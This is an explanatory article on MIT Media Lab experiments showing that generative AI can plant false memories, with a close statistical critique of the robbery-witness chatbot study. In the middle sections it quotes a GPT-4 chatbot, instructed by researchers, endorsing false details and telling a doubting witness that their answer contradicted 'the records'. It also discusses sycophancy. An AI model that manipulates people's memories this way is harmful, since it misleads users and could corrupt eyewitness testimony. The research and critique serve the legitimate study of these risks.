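# MIT Media Lab experiments on generative AI and false memory before October 2026

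## What was reported in October 2026, and which experiments lie behind it?

A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. Psychologists have produced false memories in the laboratory since the 1970s, usually by giving people a misleading question or a false account after they witness an event. In 2024 and 2025, a group at the MIT Media Lab led by Professor Pattie Maes released three experiments on whether generative AI (software that produces text, pictures or video on request) can also cause false memories. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and probably the best-known researcher on false memory, worked on all three. In one, a chatbot questioned people who had watched footage of an armed robbery. In another, people looked at photographs and then at AI-edited versions of them. In the third, people read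 an article and then discussed it with a chatbot that introduced errors into the conversation.

The photograph experiment returned to the news on 15 October 2026, when *The Washington Post* ran a feature on AI and memory for which Maes gave an interview. Other outlets covered the story within days. Yildirim (2026) described the experiment in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo. People viewed a series of photographs, took a break, and then saw either the same photographs or versions that AI had altered. Those who saw the altered versions later misremembered the originals more often and were too confident in their false memories.

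Montoro (2026) gave more detail the same day in *Un experimento del MIT demuestra cómo la IA puede manipular*, published by the Argentine news site Infobae. According to Montoro, Maes's team showed 200 people 24 everyday photographs (a wedding, a street, a race), and the altered versions had changed facial expressions or added military personnel or signs of climate change. Maes had told the *Post* that she considers all of this very dangerous, according to Montoro's Spanish translation. By 27 October, HuffPost Greece had also covered the story in *Μπορεί η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη να μας δημιουργήσει αναμνήσεις*, in which Orfanidou (2026) asked whether AI can give us memories of events that never took place.

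As outlets repeated the story, some presented the experiment as new. *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence* (Leong, 2026), on the hardware site HotHardware, called it "a recent MIT study". *研究证实AI篡改图像可植入虚假记忆* (DoNews, 2026), a brief published on 19 October by a Chinese technology site, incorrectly stated that Maes's team carried out the experiment in October 2026. According to a disclaimer under the brief, an AI model wrote it automatically.

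### The photograph study dates from 2024

The October reports describe the experiment in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), the only one of the group's experiments that started with 24 photographs. It had 200 participants in four groups of 50, but the sample size alone would not identify it, because the robbery experiment also had 200 participants. The edits to the photographs also match those in the reports. The researchers changed a woman's expression in one picture and a runner's ethnicity in another, and added a military vehicle to a third. Their sample questionnaire includes a wedding scene and the question of whether the bride was smiling.

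The retellings introduced some errors. Montoro and DoNews both report that AI added signs of climate change, but the researchers removed melting ice from a picture. Yildirim describes two groups of participants, one that saw the same photographs again and one that saw altered ones. The experiment had four groups, because the researchers also used AI to turn photographs into five-second videos. Videos made from edited photographs had the largest effect, with about twice as many false memories as in the comparison group.

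The paper first appeared in September 2024 as a preprint, a manuscript posted online before formal publication. The MIT Media Lab's list of press coverage includes a *New Scientist* article on the photograph study, dated 26 September 2024. A day later Elgan (2024), in *Synthetic human memories*, warned of "a disturbing new development". The final version, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), *Synthetic Human Memories*, came out on 25 April 2025 at the CHI conference in Yokohama. CHI is the main conference on human-computer interaction, a field in which a conference paper counts as a full publication. The abstract gives the same sample, four groups and headline figures as the preprint, so there is no sign that the researchers collected more data between the two versions.

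By October 2026, the "new" study had been public for about two years and in its final form for almost eighteen months. The press had also covered it more than once. Flam wrote about the group's three memory experiments for Bloomberg in August 2025, in *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it*. In April 2026, the neuroscientist and writer Tim Requarth interviewed Loftus for an essay in the magazine Longreads about an app that let people make AI videos of themselves, and he cited the photograph study as her recent work with MIT (Requarth, 2026).

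There is no evidence that Maes was talking to the *Post* about newer work. The MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI-Implanted False Memories*, lists three publications, none later than April 2025, and the group does not seem to have released newer data on this question elsewhere. Maes could have meant an unpublished experiment, but every identifying detail in the October reports fits the 2024 preprint.

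This is only a minor criticism of the *Post*, whose feature covered research by several groups on memory for political events, crimes and films. Some of that research was recent, including an experiment at Georgetown University and the University of Washington on misleading AI summaries of video. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) described that experiment at the end of September. A reader of the follow-up stories could easily confuse this newer work with the older MIT experiments. The date also matters because the photograph study used image and video tools from 2024, and its results don't show how tools released since then affect memory.

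### The order of the three experiments

The robbery experiment appeared first. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) posted it as a preprint, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, on 8 August 2024, and the photograph preprint followed in September. With only about a month between them, the two projects must have overlapped, so the photograph study should not be treated as a later extension prompted by the reception of the robbery experiment. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) presented the article experiment, *Slip Through the Chat*, at a conference on intelligent user interfaces (IUI) in March 2025. This was a month before the photograph study was formally published, but about half a year after its preprint appeared.

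| | Witness interviews | Photographs | Article discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public | Preprint, August 2024 | Preprint, September 2024 | Conference paper, March 2025 |
| Formal publication | None found | CHI, April 2025 | IUI, March 2025 |
| Participants | 200, in four groups | 200, in four groups | 180, in five groups |
| Original material | Silent video of an armed robbery | 24 photographs | An article |
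| Source of false information | Misleading questions, from a form or a chatbot | AI-edited photographs, and videos made from them | A misleading summary or a misleading chatbot |
| Comparison group | No questioning before the test | The unedited photographs again | Nothing between article and test |

The Media Lab still lists the witness study only as a preprint, and no journal version appears to exist more than two years on. This is a little surprising, because its results have had at least as much attention as those of the other two studies. *The Atlantic* covered research on chatbots and false memories within weeks of the preprint, and Flam's column opens with the robbery. The lack of a published version does not make the results wrong, but the experiment most relevant to police interviews has not been through the conference review that the other two passed.

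Flam describes Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the Media Lab, as lead author of all three experiments. His name comes first on the photograph and article papers, but Samantha Chan's comes first on the witness paper. Only Chan, Pataranutaporn, Maes and Loftus co-wrote all three papers. Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok, whose address on the photograph paper is the University of the Thai Chamber of Commerce in Bangkok, co-wrote the photograph and article papers.

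### From memory aids to false memories

Maes's group came to the subject by building devices to help people remember. In 2024 Wazeer Zulfikar, Chan and Maes presented Memoro, an assistant that listens to a conversation, uses a large language model (the kind of AI that writes a chatbot's replies) to work out what its user is trying to recall, and offers a brief prompt. The group's MemPal helps older people find things they have misplaced at home. In the same year, some of the people behind Memoro, including Zulfikar, also worked on the witness study, which tested whether AI can distort a memory.

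A tool that aids memory can also distort it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues trace the idea of the memory aid back to the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart, who imagined the computer as an external store for the mind's contents. A phone's photo library is such a store, and phones now edit the photos in it. The researchers point to features that remove unwanted elements from a picture or combine the best parts of several shots, sometimes as the camera takes it. Someone who later uses the picture to check what happened sees a scene that differs from what was in front of the camera. *Remember You* (2026), a study of chatbots that imitate dead relatives, also connects memory aids with false memories. It names Memoro among AI systems for recording and recalling experience, and warns that such systems can create false memories by editing, deleting or replacing information.

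Pataranutaporn and Maes had also studied deception with other colleagues, looking at whether people believe false statements more readily when an AI gives a dishonest explanation for them. In that research, readers can still doubt the claim in front of them. Pataranutaporn told Flam that memory is different, because no one needs to build a convincing fake of a newspaper's website if people can be led to think they once read the story there. "People don't usually question their own memory," he said.

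The engineers had no way of measuring any of this, and Loftus had spent fifty years developing one. She had mainly studied how police and prosecutors can alter a witness's memory by the way they ask questions. Later she studied whether people could come to remember events that never happened. In her 1995 "lost in the mall" study, participants read short accounts of events from their own childhood, including a made-up story about getting lost in a shopping mall. A quarter of the participants came to remember the made-up event, as did 35% in a recent replication with a larger sample.

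In another group's study, faked photographs also produced false memories. Half of the participants developed a complete or partial false memory after three interviews based on a doctored childhood photograph. Pataranutaporn and colleagues build on these experiments but note that they were limited because a researcher had to doctor each image by hand, win the participant's trust and conduct the interviews. Generative AI removes much of that labour. Their three experiments set out to test whether the effect persists when a machine does the work.

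### How to measure a false memory

The method goes back to *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, which Loftus and John Palmer published in 1974. In their first experiment, students watched short films of traffic accidents and then estimated the speed of the cars. The question was the same for every student except for the verb describing the crash, which was "smashed", "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted". The average estimate was about 40 miles per hour for "smashed" and about 32 for "contacted".

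That result is ambiguous. A student who cannot decide between 30 and 40 may pick the number that fits the verb, in which case the question has changed the answer but not the memory. So Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment, in which 150 students watched a film of a crash. Fifty were asked about the cars' speed using the verb "smashed", fifty were asked using "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them answered ten questions about the film, including whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but sixteen of the "smashed" group said they had seen it, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those not asked about speed.

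Loftus and Palmer's experiment has all the main parts of the MIT experiments. People are first shown some original material, in this case the film. They then receive false information about it, which here was very subtle, a single verb implying a worse crash than the one on screen. Finally, they take a memory test on the original material. The misinformation effect is psychologists' term for the tendency of false information received after an event to change what people report about it. In the MIT experiments, the original material is the robbery video, the photographs and the article, and the false information comes from the chatbot's questions, the edited pictures and the chatbot's errors.

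Researchers call the broken-glass question a critical item, a test question about a detail on which participants received false information. Most questions in such a test are usually about details that were not falsified, partly to disguise the test's purpose and partly to check participants' memory in general. In the photograph study, the researchers edited 12 of the 24 images, so half of the test questions were critical items. The witness study had five misleading questions. Flam quotes one of them, about whether there was a security camera near the place where the robbers parked their car. It falsely implies that the robbers came by car, when they had come on foot. The critical item in the later test is the question about how they arrived.

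In Loftus and Palmer's control group, which received no false information, six students (about 12%) reported broken glass although nobody had suggested anything to them about the speed of the cars. People guess, fill gaps with what crashes usually look like, or were not watching. An experimenter who had tested only the "smashed" group would have found that 32% "remembered" glass and blamed the leading question for all of it. Subtracting the control group's 12% leaves 20 percentage points that the verb accounts for. For "hit", the same subtraction leaves only two points, or one student in fifty, which is too few to mean anything.

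In MIT's photograph study, people who saw the unedited pictures both times still gave a wrong answer on almost 19% of the critical items. In the group that AI misled most, the figure was a little under 39%, so roughly half of that group's errors would probably have happened without any AI editing. A headline that gives only the higher figure makes the effect look about twice as large as it was.

The control conditions also differ, which affects what each comparison means. In the photograph study, the control group looked at the true pictures a second time, which must have refreshed their memory of them. The witness study's control group watched the video only once and took the test without being interviewed. The article experiment had a control group that did nothing between reading and testing, but it also had people who read an honest summary or talked to an honest chatbot. It is therefore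 the only one of the three that can separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of hearing falsehoods from one.

### What a wrong answer can mean

In all three experiments, a "false memory" is in practice a wrong answer to a question about a detail, which is much less than the phrase suggests. Leong wrote of people who "confidently remember events that never actually took place", which fairly describes the shopping-mall study. But in the photograph experiment, a participant may have agreed only that there was a stop sign in a street scene that had none. Participants could also answer "unsure", which the researchers did not count as a false memory.

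The leading explanation for why someone who has seen the original gets such a detail wrong is a failure of source monitoring, the mental work of judging where a memory came from. The psychologist Marcia Johnson, who developed the idea, argued that memories carry no label recording their origin. As Requarth explains her work, people infer the origin from how vivid the memory is, how well its spatial details fit together, and how easily it comes to mind. Memories of real events usually rate higher on all three than memories of imagined things, but the two overlap, and "true and false memories arise in the same way", as Johnson put it in 2006. Memories of an edited photograph and its original are hard to tell apart because the edited version is as sharp, shows nearly the same scene, and appeared on the same screen a few minutes later.

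Loftus gave Requarth an example from her own life. When she was in high school, her family's house burned down in a large fire in Los Angeles, and a magazine printed photographs of it. She has looked at the magazine again many times since, and now believes that everything she remembers of the fire comes from the pictures. This did no harm because the pictures were accurate, but if someone had retouched them, she would have had little left to check them against.

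Participants can also answer wrongly without confusing their sources. One may never have noticed the street corner in the original photograph, seen the stop sign in the edited version, and reasonably concluded that it had been there all along. Another may remember both versions and trust the later one, or suspect that the experimenter wants a yes. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza raised this objection to Loftus's early work in 1985. They argued that misleading information could produce the usual results without damaging anyone's memory of the original event, because people who had forgotten or never noticed the detail would answer from whatever they had heard since. The objection applies to AI as much as to a human interviewer, and it cannot be ruled out with a single yes-or-no question. Confidence ratings, which all three MIT experiments collected, help somewhat because a person who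 is guessing should feel unsure. Only the witness study included a delayed test, a week after the robbery video, to show whether the errors lasted.

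## What happened when a chatbot questioned witnesses to a filmed robbery?

The witness study compares three ways of asking people the same misleading questions just after they watch a filmed robbery: a survey form, a pre-scripted chatbot that asks fixed questions and doesn't comment on the answers, and a generative chatbot, which uses a large language model to write its replies. Chan and colleagues preregistered three predictions. They expected the generative chatbot to cause more false memories than the survey, and more than the pre-scripted chatbot. They also expected age, gender and education to affect how strongly the chatbots influenced people. They treated how long the false memories would last as an exploratory question and registered no prediction about it.

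### From the video to the test

The researchers recruited adults fluent in English through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies, and aimed for equal numbers of men and women. As a cover story, they told participants that the study was about what happens when people watch footage of a crime. Everyone then watched two and a half minutes of silent security-camera video from a real armed robbery at the Sayford Supermarket in April 2019, without being able to pause it. Afterwards they rated their emotional state and played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes, which created a delay before the next step.

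A random draw then assigned 50 people to each of four conditions:

- In the control condition, people answered no questions before the memory test.
- In the survey condition, they filled in a Google form with 25 yes-or-no questions about the video.
- In the pre-scripted condition, they answered the same 25 questions in a chat window. The researchers introduced the program as an AI police chatbot, and it moved on after every answer.
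- In the generative condition, the questions and the police introduction were the same, but OpenAI's GPT-4 commented on each answer before the next question.

After another two and a half minutes of filler and ratings of how demanding the task had been, participants took a 25-question memory test, answering on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"). The first session took 30 to 45 minutes. About a week later, the researchers asked the same people to recall the video, without showing it again, and to retake the test.

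Five of the 25 interview questions were misleading. Each was about one thing but also mentioned a false detail. To answer the question about the security camera, for instance, a witness has to picture the scene outside the store, which the question describes as including a car. The witness can answer yes or no about the camera without ever challenging the mention of the car.

| What the question was ostensibly about | False detail mentioned on the way |
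|---|---|
| Whether there was a security camera outside the store | The robbers came by car |
| Whether a male customer resisted | A robber brandished a knife |
| Whether the robber tried to steal anything besides the cash | The cash went into a backpack |
| Whether the cashier handed over money at gunpoint | The robber wore a brown hoodie |
| Whether the customer at the counter got down on the ground | The robber had a tattoo |

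The memory test had five matching critical items that asked directly about these details, and the correct answer to each was no. The researchers counted any answer above the midpoint of the scale as a false memory, whether the person leaned slightly towards yes or was certain.

The researchers gave GPT-4 written instructions to assess each answer in no more than 60 words. It had to describe correct answers as consistent with the evidence and, on the five misleading questions, do the same for answers that accepted the false detail. It had to tell participants who gave the opposite answers that these did not fit the evidence, or did not match what most people had said. The chatbot therefore confirmed true and false details in the same official tone. When one participant answered yes to the camera question, the chatbot replied that this was correct, said the camera had probably filmed the robbers'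 vehicle, and added, "Your attention to this detail is commendable".

The control condition in this design has a weakness. The survey form follows an experiment in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975), in which 150 students watched a film shot from inside a car that ends up hitting a baby carriage. Fifty of them answered 40 ordinary questions plus five with a false premise, such as one about children getting on a school bus that was not in the film. Another fifty answered the same 40 plus five asking directly whether they had seen the school bus and the other missing items. The control group answered only the 40 ordinary questions. All three groups had therefore recalled the film before the final test a week later.

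The MIT control group went straight on to the test, while the others spent 10 to 20 minutes answering questions. Any difference between the control group and the others therefore combines the effects of the false details, the questioning itself and the longer wait. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, recommend that a control procedure be identical to the experimental one except for the factor under study. The two main predictions concerned comparisons among the three questioned groups, which come much closer to that standard.

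### Errors right after the interview

| Condition | False memories per person (of 5), same day | Share of critical items, same day | Share of critical items, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 1.08 | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Pre-scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the day itself, the generative chatbot group gave about 3.4 times as many false answers as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. The error counts did not follow a bell curve, so the researchers compared ranks instead of averages. The four conditions differed overall (P = 0.0000004, where P is the probability of differences at least this large if the conditions had the same effect). All three questioned groups made more errors than the control group, with P = 0.006 for the survey form, 0.001 for the pre-scripted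 chatbot and well under 0.001 for the generative chatbot. The generative chatbot also produced more errors than the survey form (P = 0.012) and the pre-scripted chatbot (P = 0.040). The pre-scripted chatbot and the survey form did not differ detectably (P = 0.59), so putting the questions in a chat window labeled as a police chatbot had no clear effect.

The P value of 0.040 for the difference between the generative and pre-scripted chatbots calls for some caution. Running six pairwise tests raises the odds that at least one will fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so researchers correct for the number of tests. Chan and colleagues name the strict Bonferroni correction in their methods section, but the values they report come from a milder one, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Converting the published values to Bonferroni gives about 0.046 for the generative chatbot against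 the survey form and about 0.20 for the generative against the pre-scripted chatbot, so only the first of the two predicted differences holds up under both corrections. Correcting for six comparisons is arguably too harsh, since the researchers had predicted only two of them, but correcting for two still leaves the pre-scripted comparison at about 0.07. The gap between the two chatbots is about half a false memory per person, with a margin of error roughly as large.

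Only the comparison between the two chatbots isolates the effect of GPT-4's comments, because both programs asked the same questions in the same kind of chat window with the same police label. The result is in the predicted direction and is probably real, but unfortunately it is the weakest of the headline findings and would benefit most from a replication.

### A share of answers, not of people

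The figure of 36.4% is a share of answers, but it is easy to misread as a share of people, partly because of how Chan and colleagues word it. Fifty people in each condition answered five critical items, and in the generative condition 91 of the 250 answers were false. Chan and colleagues correctly describe the figure as a share of users' responses in their abstract, as does the MIT Media Lab on its project page. In the results section, however, the researchers write that the chatbot misled 36.4% of users, and they describe the survey form's 21.6% as a share of participants.

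Flam wrote in her Bloomberg column that about a third of the participants who were asked misleading questions later recalled seeing the robbers arrive by car. But that figure covers all five false details together. Chan and colleagues do not report how many people falsely remembered the car, and the rate may have differed from those for the knife or the tattoo.

The share of people in the generative condition who gave at least one false answer must have been well above 36.4%, because the average and spread that the researchers report are possible only if at least 35 of the 50 did so. In the control condition, at most 27 people did, because there were only 27 false answers in total. The chatbot therefore misled most people at least once, but it failed on nearly two thirds of its attempts.

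Some of the 91 false answers may come from a general readiness to say yes. The right answer to every critical item was no, so anyone inclined to agree would be counted as having false memories, and 15 minutes with an interviewer that praises people for confirming things could make them more inclined to agree. The 20 ordinary test questions could settle this. If the generative group also said yes too often about things that no one had suggested to them, the chatbot had changed how people answer as well as what they remember. Chan and colleagues report each group's confidence in its true memories but not how many of the ordinary questions each group got wrong. Their raw data are online, so other researchers could check.

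A smaller question is whether exclusions were spread evenly across the conditions. Thirty-nine people, roughly one in six of those who got far enough to be counted, failed the attention checks in the first session, and the researchers recruited replacements until they had 200 complete responses. They also excluded people with technical problems or incomplete submissions, but didn't report how many. Replacing inattentive participants is normal in online research, where some people click through without reading. But if one condition lost many more people than another, the groups would no longer be a purely random split. A long typed conversation could plausibly wear out impatient people who would have completed the control condition. The paper has no breakdown by condition, and the direction of any such bias is hard to guess, since attentive people take in more of the original video but also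 more of the misleading question.

### One week later

Only six of the 200 people missed the second session, one or two from each condition. Everyone who returned passed that session's attention checks.

The generative chatbot group's share of false answers barely changed, from 36.4% to 36.8%. Chan and colleagues write in their abstract that the number of false memories remained constant. The share rose more in the other groups, from 10.8% to 20.4% in the control group (from 27 false answers to 50, with one person fewer taking the test), from 21.6% to 29.2% in the survey group, and only from 26.8% to 28.4% in the pre-scripted group.

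The generative chatbot's lead over the control condition therefore shrank from about 3.4 times to 1.8 times, or from 26 percentage points to 16. It shrank because people in the control condition, whom nobody had interviewed, made more errors than before, while the generative group made as many as before. The lead over the survey form shrank for the same reason, from 1.7 times to about 1.3.

After a week, the only pairwise difference that was still statistically significant was between the generative chatbot and the control condition (P = 0.001). The generative chatbot no longer differed reliably from the survey form (P = 0.15) or the pre-scripted chatbot (P = 0.10). The advantage over the survey form matters because it was the study's first registered prediction and the reason for thinking that AI adds anything to an old problem. The experiment cannot establish whether that advantage lasted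 seven days. The generative group was still eight points ahead of the survey group, but with fewer than 50 people in each, a real difference of that size would often go undetected.

News coverage has mostly reported the larger ratio, measured the same day. For example, a Chinese report on the *Post*'s October 2026 feature repeats that people questioned by the chatbot formed three times as many false memories as the control group, but omits the ratio a week later.

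### Are chatbot-induced memories "more stable"?

Between the first and second tests, false memories increased significantly in the control and survey conditions (P = 0.003 and P = 0.01) but not in either chatbot condition (P = 0.49 for the pre-scripted chatbot and P = 0.95 for the generative one). Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots "may be more stable over time", perhaps because an engaging conversation fixes the false detail more firmly from the start.

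The statistics do not support this step, because the researchers tested each group separately against its own earlier score and then compared which changes were significant. In *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, Bland and Altman (2011) simulated 10,000 trials in which two groups received treatments with identical effects, and tested each group separately for a change. In 37% of the trials, one group showed a significant change and the other did not. Depending on the size of the change, this rate can reach 50% with two groups and 75% with three. By the same formula, it can reach 87.5% with four, the number in the MIT experiment. Makin and Orban de Xivry include this error in their list of ten, and both papers recommend testing the difference between the groups' changes directly.

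In this case that would mean testing whether the control group's increase, about half a false memory per person, was larger than the generative group's increase of almost nothing. The paper has no such test. Judging by how much people's scores varied, the difference between the generative chatbot and control groups might or might not be statistically significant. A significant difference between the generative chatbot and survey groups is less likely, because the survey group's increase was smaller than the control group's.

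The average can also stay constant while many individual counts change. The test the researchers used on each group ignores people whose score stayed the same. In its usual form, it gives the published result for the generative chatbot only if about 27 of the 49 people, more than half, had a different number of false memories the second time. Their increases and decreases roughly balanced.

Even if a direct test confirmed that the control group changed more, a simpler explanation than durable chatbot memories would be that the first memory test misled the control group. Those participants first heard of a getaway car when a test question asked whether they had seen the robbers arrive in one. A week later the same question would have sounded familiar, and some of them may have mistaken that familiarity for memory. Chan and colleagues attribute the increase to failures of source monitoring,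 and the control group had received no suggestions except those in the test.

The wording of one test question makes this more likely. Participants were asked whether they saw the robber pulling out "the knife", which implies that there was a knife. Loftus had already described an experiment with 100 students in which people asked whether they had seen "the" broken headlight said yes more often than people asked about "a" broken headlight, whether or not there was one in the film. The test was meant to measure the effects of misleading questions, but this question was itself mildly misleading, and everyone in the control group answered it at the first session.

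Her baby-carriage experiment suggests how large the effect of a direct question might be. A week after the film, students who had answered questions with a false premise said yes to 29.2% of the items about things that were not in it. Those who had only been asked directly about the missing things said yes to 15.6%, and the control group to 8.4%. Direct questions therefore seem to cause some of the same errors as false premises, although the difference between 15.6% and 8.4% was not statistically significant. Ordinary forgetting over a week could also account for part of the MIT control group's decline.

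By coincidence, the MIT survey group also stood at 29.2% after a week. Chan and colleagues cite the match as agreement with the older result, but the control groups' rates were very different. The students misled in 1975 were 21 points above a control group that had never been asked about the missing items. The MIT survey group was only nine points above a control group that had been asked about all of them, and that gap was not significant (P = 0.09). By the second session, the experiment could no longer clearly detect the ordinary misinformation effect, which psychologists have reproduced for fifty years. The first test had probably made the control group a poor measure of what unquestioned witnesses remember, since the effect itself is unlikely to have disappeared.

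The researchers could have avoided this by not testing half the participants in each condition until the second week. The follow-up does show that the false answers did not fade. People questioned by the generative chatbot were still 16 points worse than the control group a week after a single conversation, and if the first test did contaminate the control group, the true gap was larger. This is worrying for anyone thinking of using such a chatbot on real witnesses, whether or not its false memories are unusually durable.

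### Who was more susceptible?

The researchers ran a regression to find out which people were most easily misled. It estimated how each of 16 characteristics, including age, education, emotional response to the video, trust in the AI and enjoyment of thinking, related to the number of false memories while holding the others fixed. Three characteristics were significantly related to same-day false memories. People had more false memories if they had less experience of chatbots (P = 0.0003), more experience of AI in general (P = 0.001) or more interest in crime and investigations (P = 0.01).

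The third registered prediction named age, gender and education as examples of individual factors that would affect false memories, but none of the three was significantly associated with them (all P values were 0.19 or higher). Chan and colleagues nevertheless write that the findings support this prediction, because some other individual factors mattered.

A more basic problem is that the published regression doesn't test whether any of these characteristics is a moderator, meaning something that changes how strongly the chatbot affects a person. To test this for interest in crime, the regression would need a term for the condition people were in and another for how that condition interacts with interest in crime. The published table has neither. The result could therefore mean that people interested in crime make more false-memory errors in every condition, including the one without an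 interview, perhaps because they know what robberies usually look like and fill in the gaps. This omission is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, a review of published studies, found that researchers who could have tested whether the sexes responded differently to a treatment did so only 29% of the time.

The regression includes ratings of how trustworthy and how empathetic the AI seemed, but 100 of the 200 participants had either filled in a form or answered no questions. The researchers also do not explain whether those people rated an AI they had not used or were left out of the analysis, which would reduce its sample to far fewer than 200.

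The table has 17 coefficients (two of them for gender), so about one would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if none of the characteristics mattered. A Bonferroni correction for 17 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.003. The p-values for both experience variables are below that threshold, but the one for interest in crime is not.

To explain the odd pair of results on experience, Chan and colleagues suggest that people new to chatbots lack scepticism towards them, while people who know AI may overestimate how well they understand chatbots. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and there is a more ordinary statistical explanation. People who know a lot about AI have usually used chatbots, so the two measures probably overlap heavily. When a regression contains two overlapping measures, each coefficient applies to unusual people, such as those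 who know more about AI than others with the same chatbot experience, or who have used chatbots less than others with the same knowledge of AI. The two coefficients are also nearly equal and opposite, at 0.56 and −0.65. If both scales run over similar ranges, the model predicts almost no difference between people who are a point higher on both and people who are a point lower on both. The finding therefore gives no reason to think that people who are generally at home with AI are either safer or more at risk.

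## Why did the generative chatbot mislead people more than a form with the same questions?

The form and both chatbots asked the same questions, so the questions cannot explain why people made more errors with the generative chatbot. The researchers had fixed the questions in advance, although Jeremy Kahn, in a Fortune article quoted by MIT News, credits the chatbot's ability to "shape each question based on the previous answers". In another press account, Flam attributes the effect to suggestions embedded in the questions, which explain why the form misled people but not why the generative chatbot misled them more.

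The generative chatbot probably misled people more because of GPT-4's replies. Moving the questions from the form to a police chat window made no clear difference (P = 0.59), but adding the replies did make a difference (P = 0.040).

The chat window and the police label may have contributed too. They account for about a third of the gap between the form and the generative chatbot, but with only 50 people per condition, their true effect could lie anywhere between slightly below zero and about two thirds of a false memory. Chan and colleagues suggest that chatbots hold people's attention better than forms do, so people absorb the false details more deeply. As evidence, they cite a significant increase in false memories in both chatbot conditions compared with the form, although the increase for the pre-scripted chatbot was not significant in their own test.

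### What GPT-4 told the witnesses

Chan and colleagues describe GPT-4's instructions in two ways that don't quite match. When they introduce the conditions, they say they prompted the chatbot to agree with the participant's answer and reinforce it. In their methods section, they say it agreed with some answers and contradicted others, and the sample conversations fit this second description.

The program also varied GPT-4's instructions between replies to make the chatbot less repetitive. For about four in five replies, the instructions were to confirm events in detail, with additional observations if possible. For about one in five, they were to stress how important the detail was for understanding the crime.

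In the exchange about the security camera, for example, the participant had typed only "yes" and had never mentioned a car. By the end, they had read about the car three times, once in the question and twice in GPT-4's reply, and a supposed police system had confirmed an answer that seemed to include it.

In the other published exchange, the GPT-4 chatbot asked whether the customer at the counter had got down on the ground when threatened by the robber with the tattoo. No robber had a tattoo, and the participant replied that they weren't sure there was a robber with one. The chatbot answered that this did not match "the records we have" and said a tattoo might have been hard to notice in the situation. It called the participant's observation valuable, though different, and added that only a small percentage of people had observed this detail. In the memory test, the same participant reported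 having seen a tattoo.

The chatbot's excuse that tattoos are easy to miss may have misled people more than its contradiction did. Someone who doesn't remember a tattoo normally has some reason to think there wasn't one, but the excuse takes that reason away. The remark about the small percentage has a similar effect. The researchers had suggested that GPT-4 appeal to what most people said, but here it implied that most people had missed the tattoo and that only an observant witness would have caught it.

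This is one conversation, chosen as an illustration. Chan and colleagues do not report how many people challenged a false detail or how many of them later gave in. Some people in the control condition also gave false answers without prompting. The researchers saved the conversations, so someone could sort the replies into endorsements and contradictions and check which more often came before a false answer. The result would still be hard to interpret, because people who accept a false detail during the interview probably remember the video less well to begin with.

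### Confirmation, repetition and authority

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that an interviewer's remarks can alter a witness's memory. For *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Maria Zaragoza and four colleagues showed people a video and then pressed them to answer questions about things that had not happened in it, so that they had to make something up. The interviewer gave confirmatory feedback on some of these answers, saying they were right, and acknowledged others neutrally. People were more likely to remember their inventions as real events if the interviewer had confirmed them. Later research by others found that this effect persisted even after people were explicitly warned that the interview had been misleading.

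Zaragoza's 2001 experiment is the closest precedent for the MIT result, and Chan and colleagues cite it. An important difference is that Zaragoza's participants had invented the details and presumably knew it at the time, whereas the MIT participants took theirs from the question. If confirmation can turn a person's own invention into a memory, it should do so at least as easily with a detail that the police seem to have supplied, but the 2001 experiment did not test that.

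Repetition could produce a similar result even without confirmation. People who filled in the form saw each false detail once before the test, while the generative chatbot often repeated it in its reply. A 1996 experiment by Karen Mitchell and Zaragoza found that repeating a suggestion makes people more likely to remember witnessing it. Varying the context strengthens the effect by making it harder to tell where the detail came from. The context varies slightly when a question about a car is followed by a comment about footage of a vehicle. If repetition does have this effect, even a chatbot that repeated each question's premise without judging the answer would cause somewhat more false memories than the form.

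Perceived authority is harder to assess. Both chatbots had the police label, so the label alone can't explain the difference between them. But only the generative chatbot spoke like the police, referring to records, evidence and "our investigation". It had also given apparently accurate feedback on 20 ordinary questions, so a witness who had just heard that several solid memories were correct had some reason to believe it about the tattoo. If trust explained the difference, one might expect people who found the AI more trustworthy to make more errors. The researchers' regression shows no clear sign of that (P = 0.40), but it is weak evidence because half of the participants had not talked to a chatbot.

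Confirmatory feedback seems the best supported of these explanations, because experiments with human interviewers have varied it separately. In the MIT experiment, the chatbot's replies combined confirmation, repetition, extra detail and claims of evidence in the same few sentences, so no analysis of the averages can separate their effects.

### Was the chatbot sycophantic?

Chan and colleagues also point to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users at the expense of the truth. They call it a critical factor, mainly in people's confidence in their false memories.

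GPT-4's instructions required it to endorse the witness's answer about the camera, so although that reply reads like flattery, it is little evidence of how GPT-4 behaves without such instructions. The tattoo reply is the opposite of sycophantic. A chatbot that simply agreed with its user would have told this witness that they were right to doubt the tattoo, which might have improved their memory before the test. Agreement strengthens whatever a witness already believes, so it does harm when the witness is wrong but some good when they are right.

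The researchers had built a chatbot that acted more like a detective with a mistaken theory, praising witnesses who supported it and correcting those who didn't. Human interviewers do this too. In *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, Milne and May cite John Baldwin's 1992 study of more than 600 police interviews with suspects in England and Wales, in which officers routinely tried to confirm what they already assumed.

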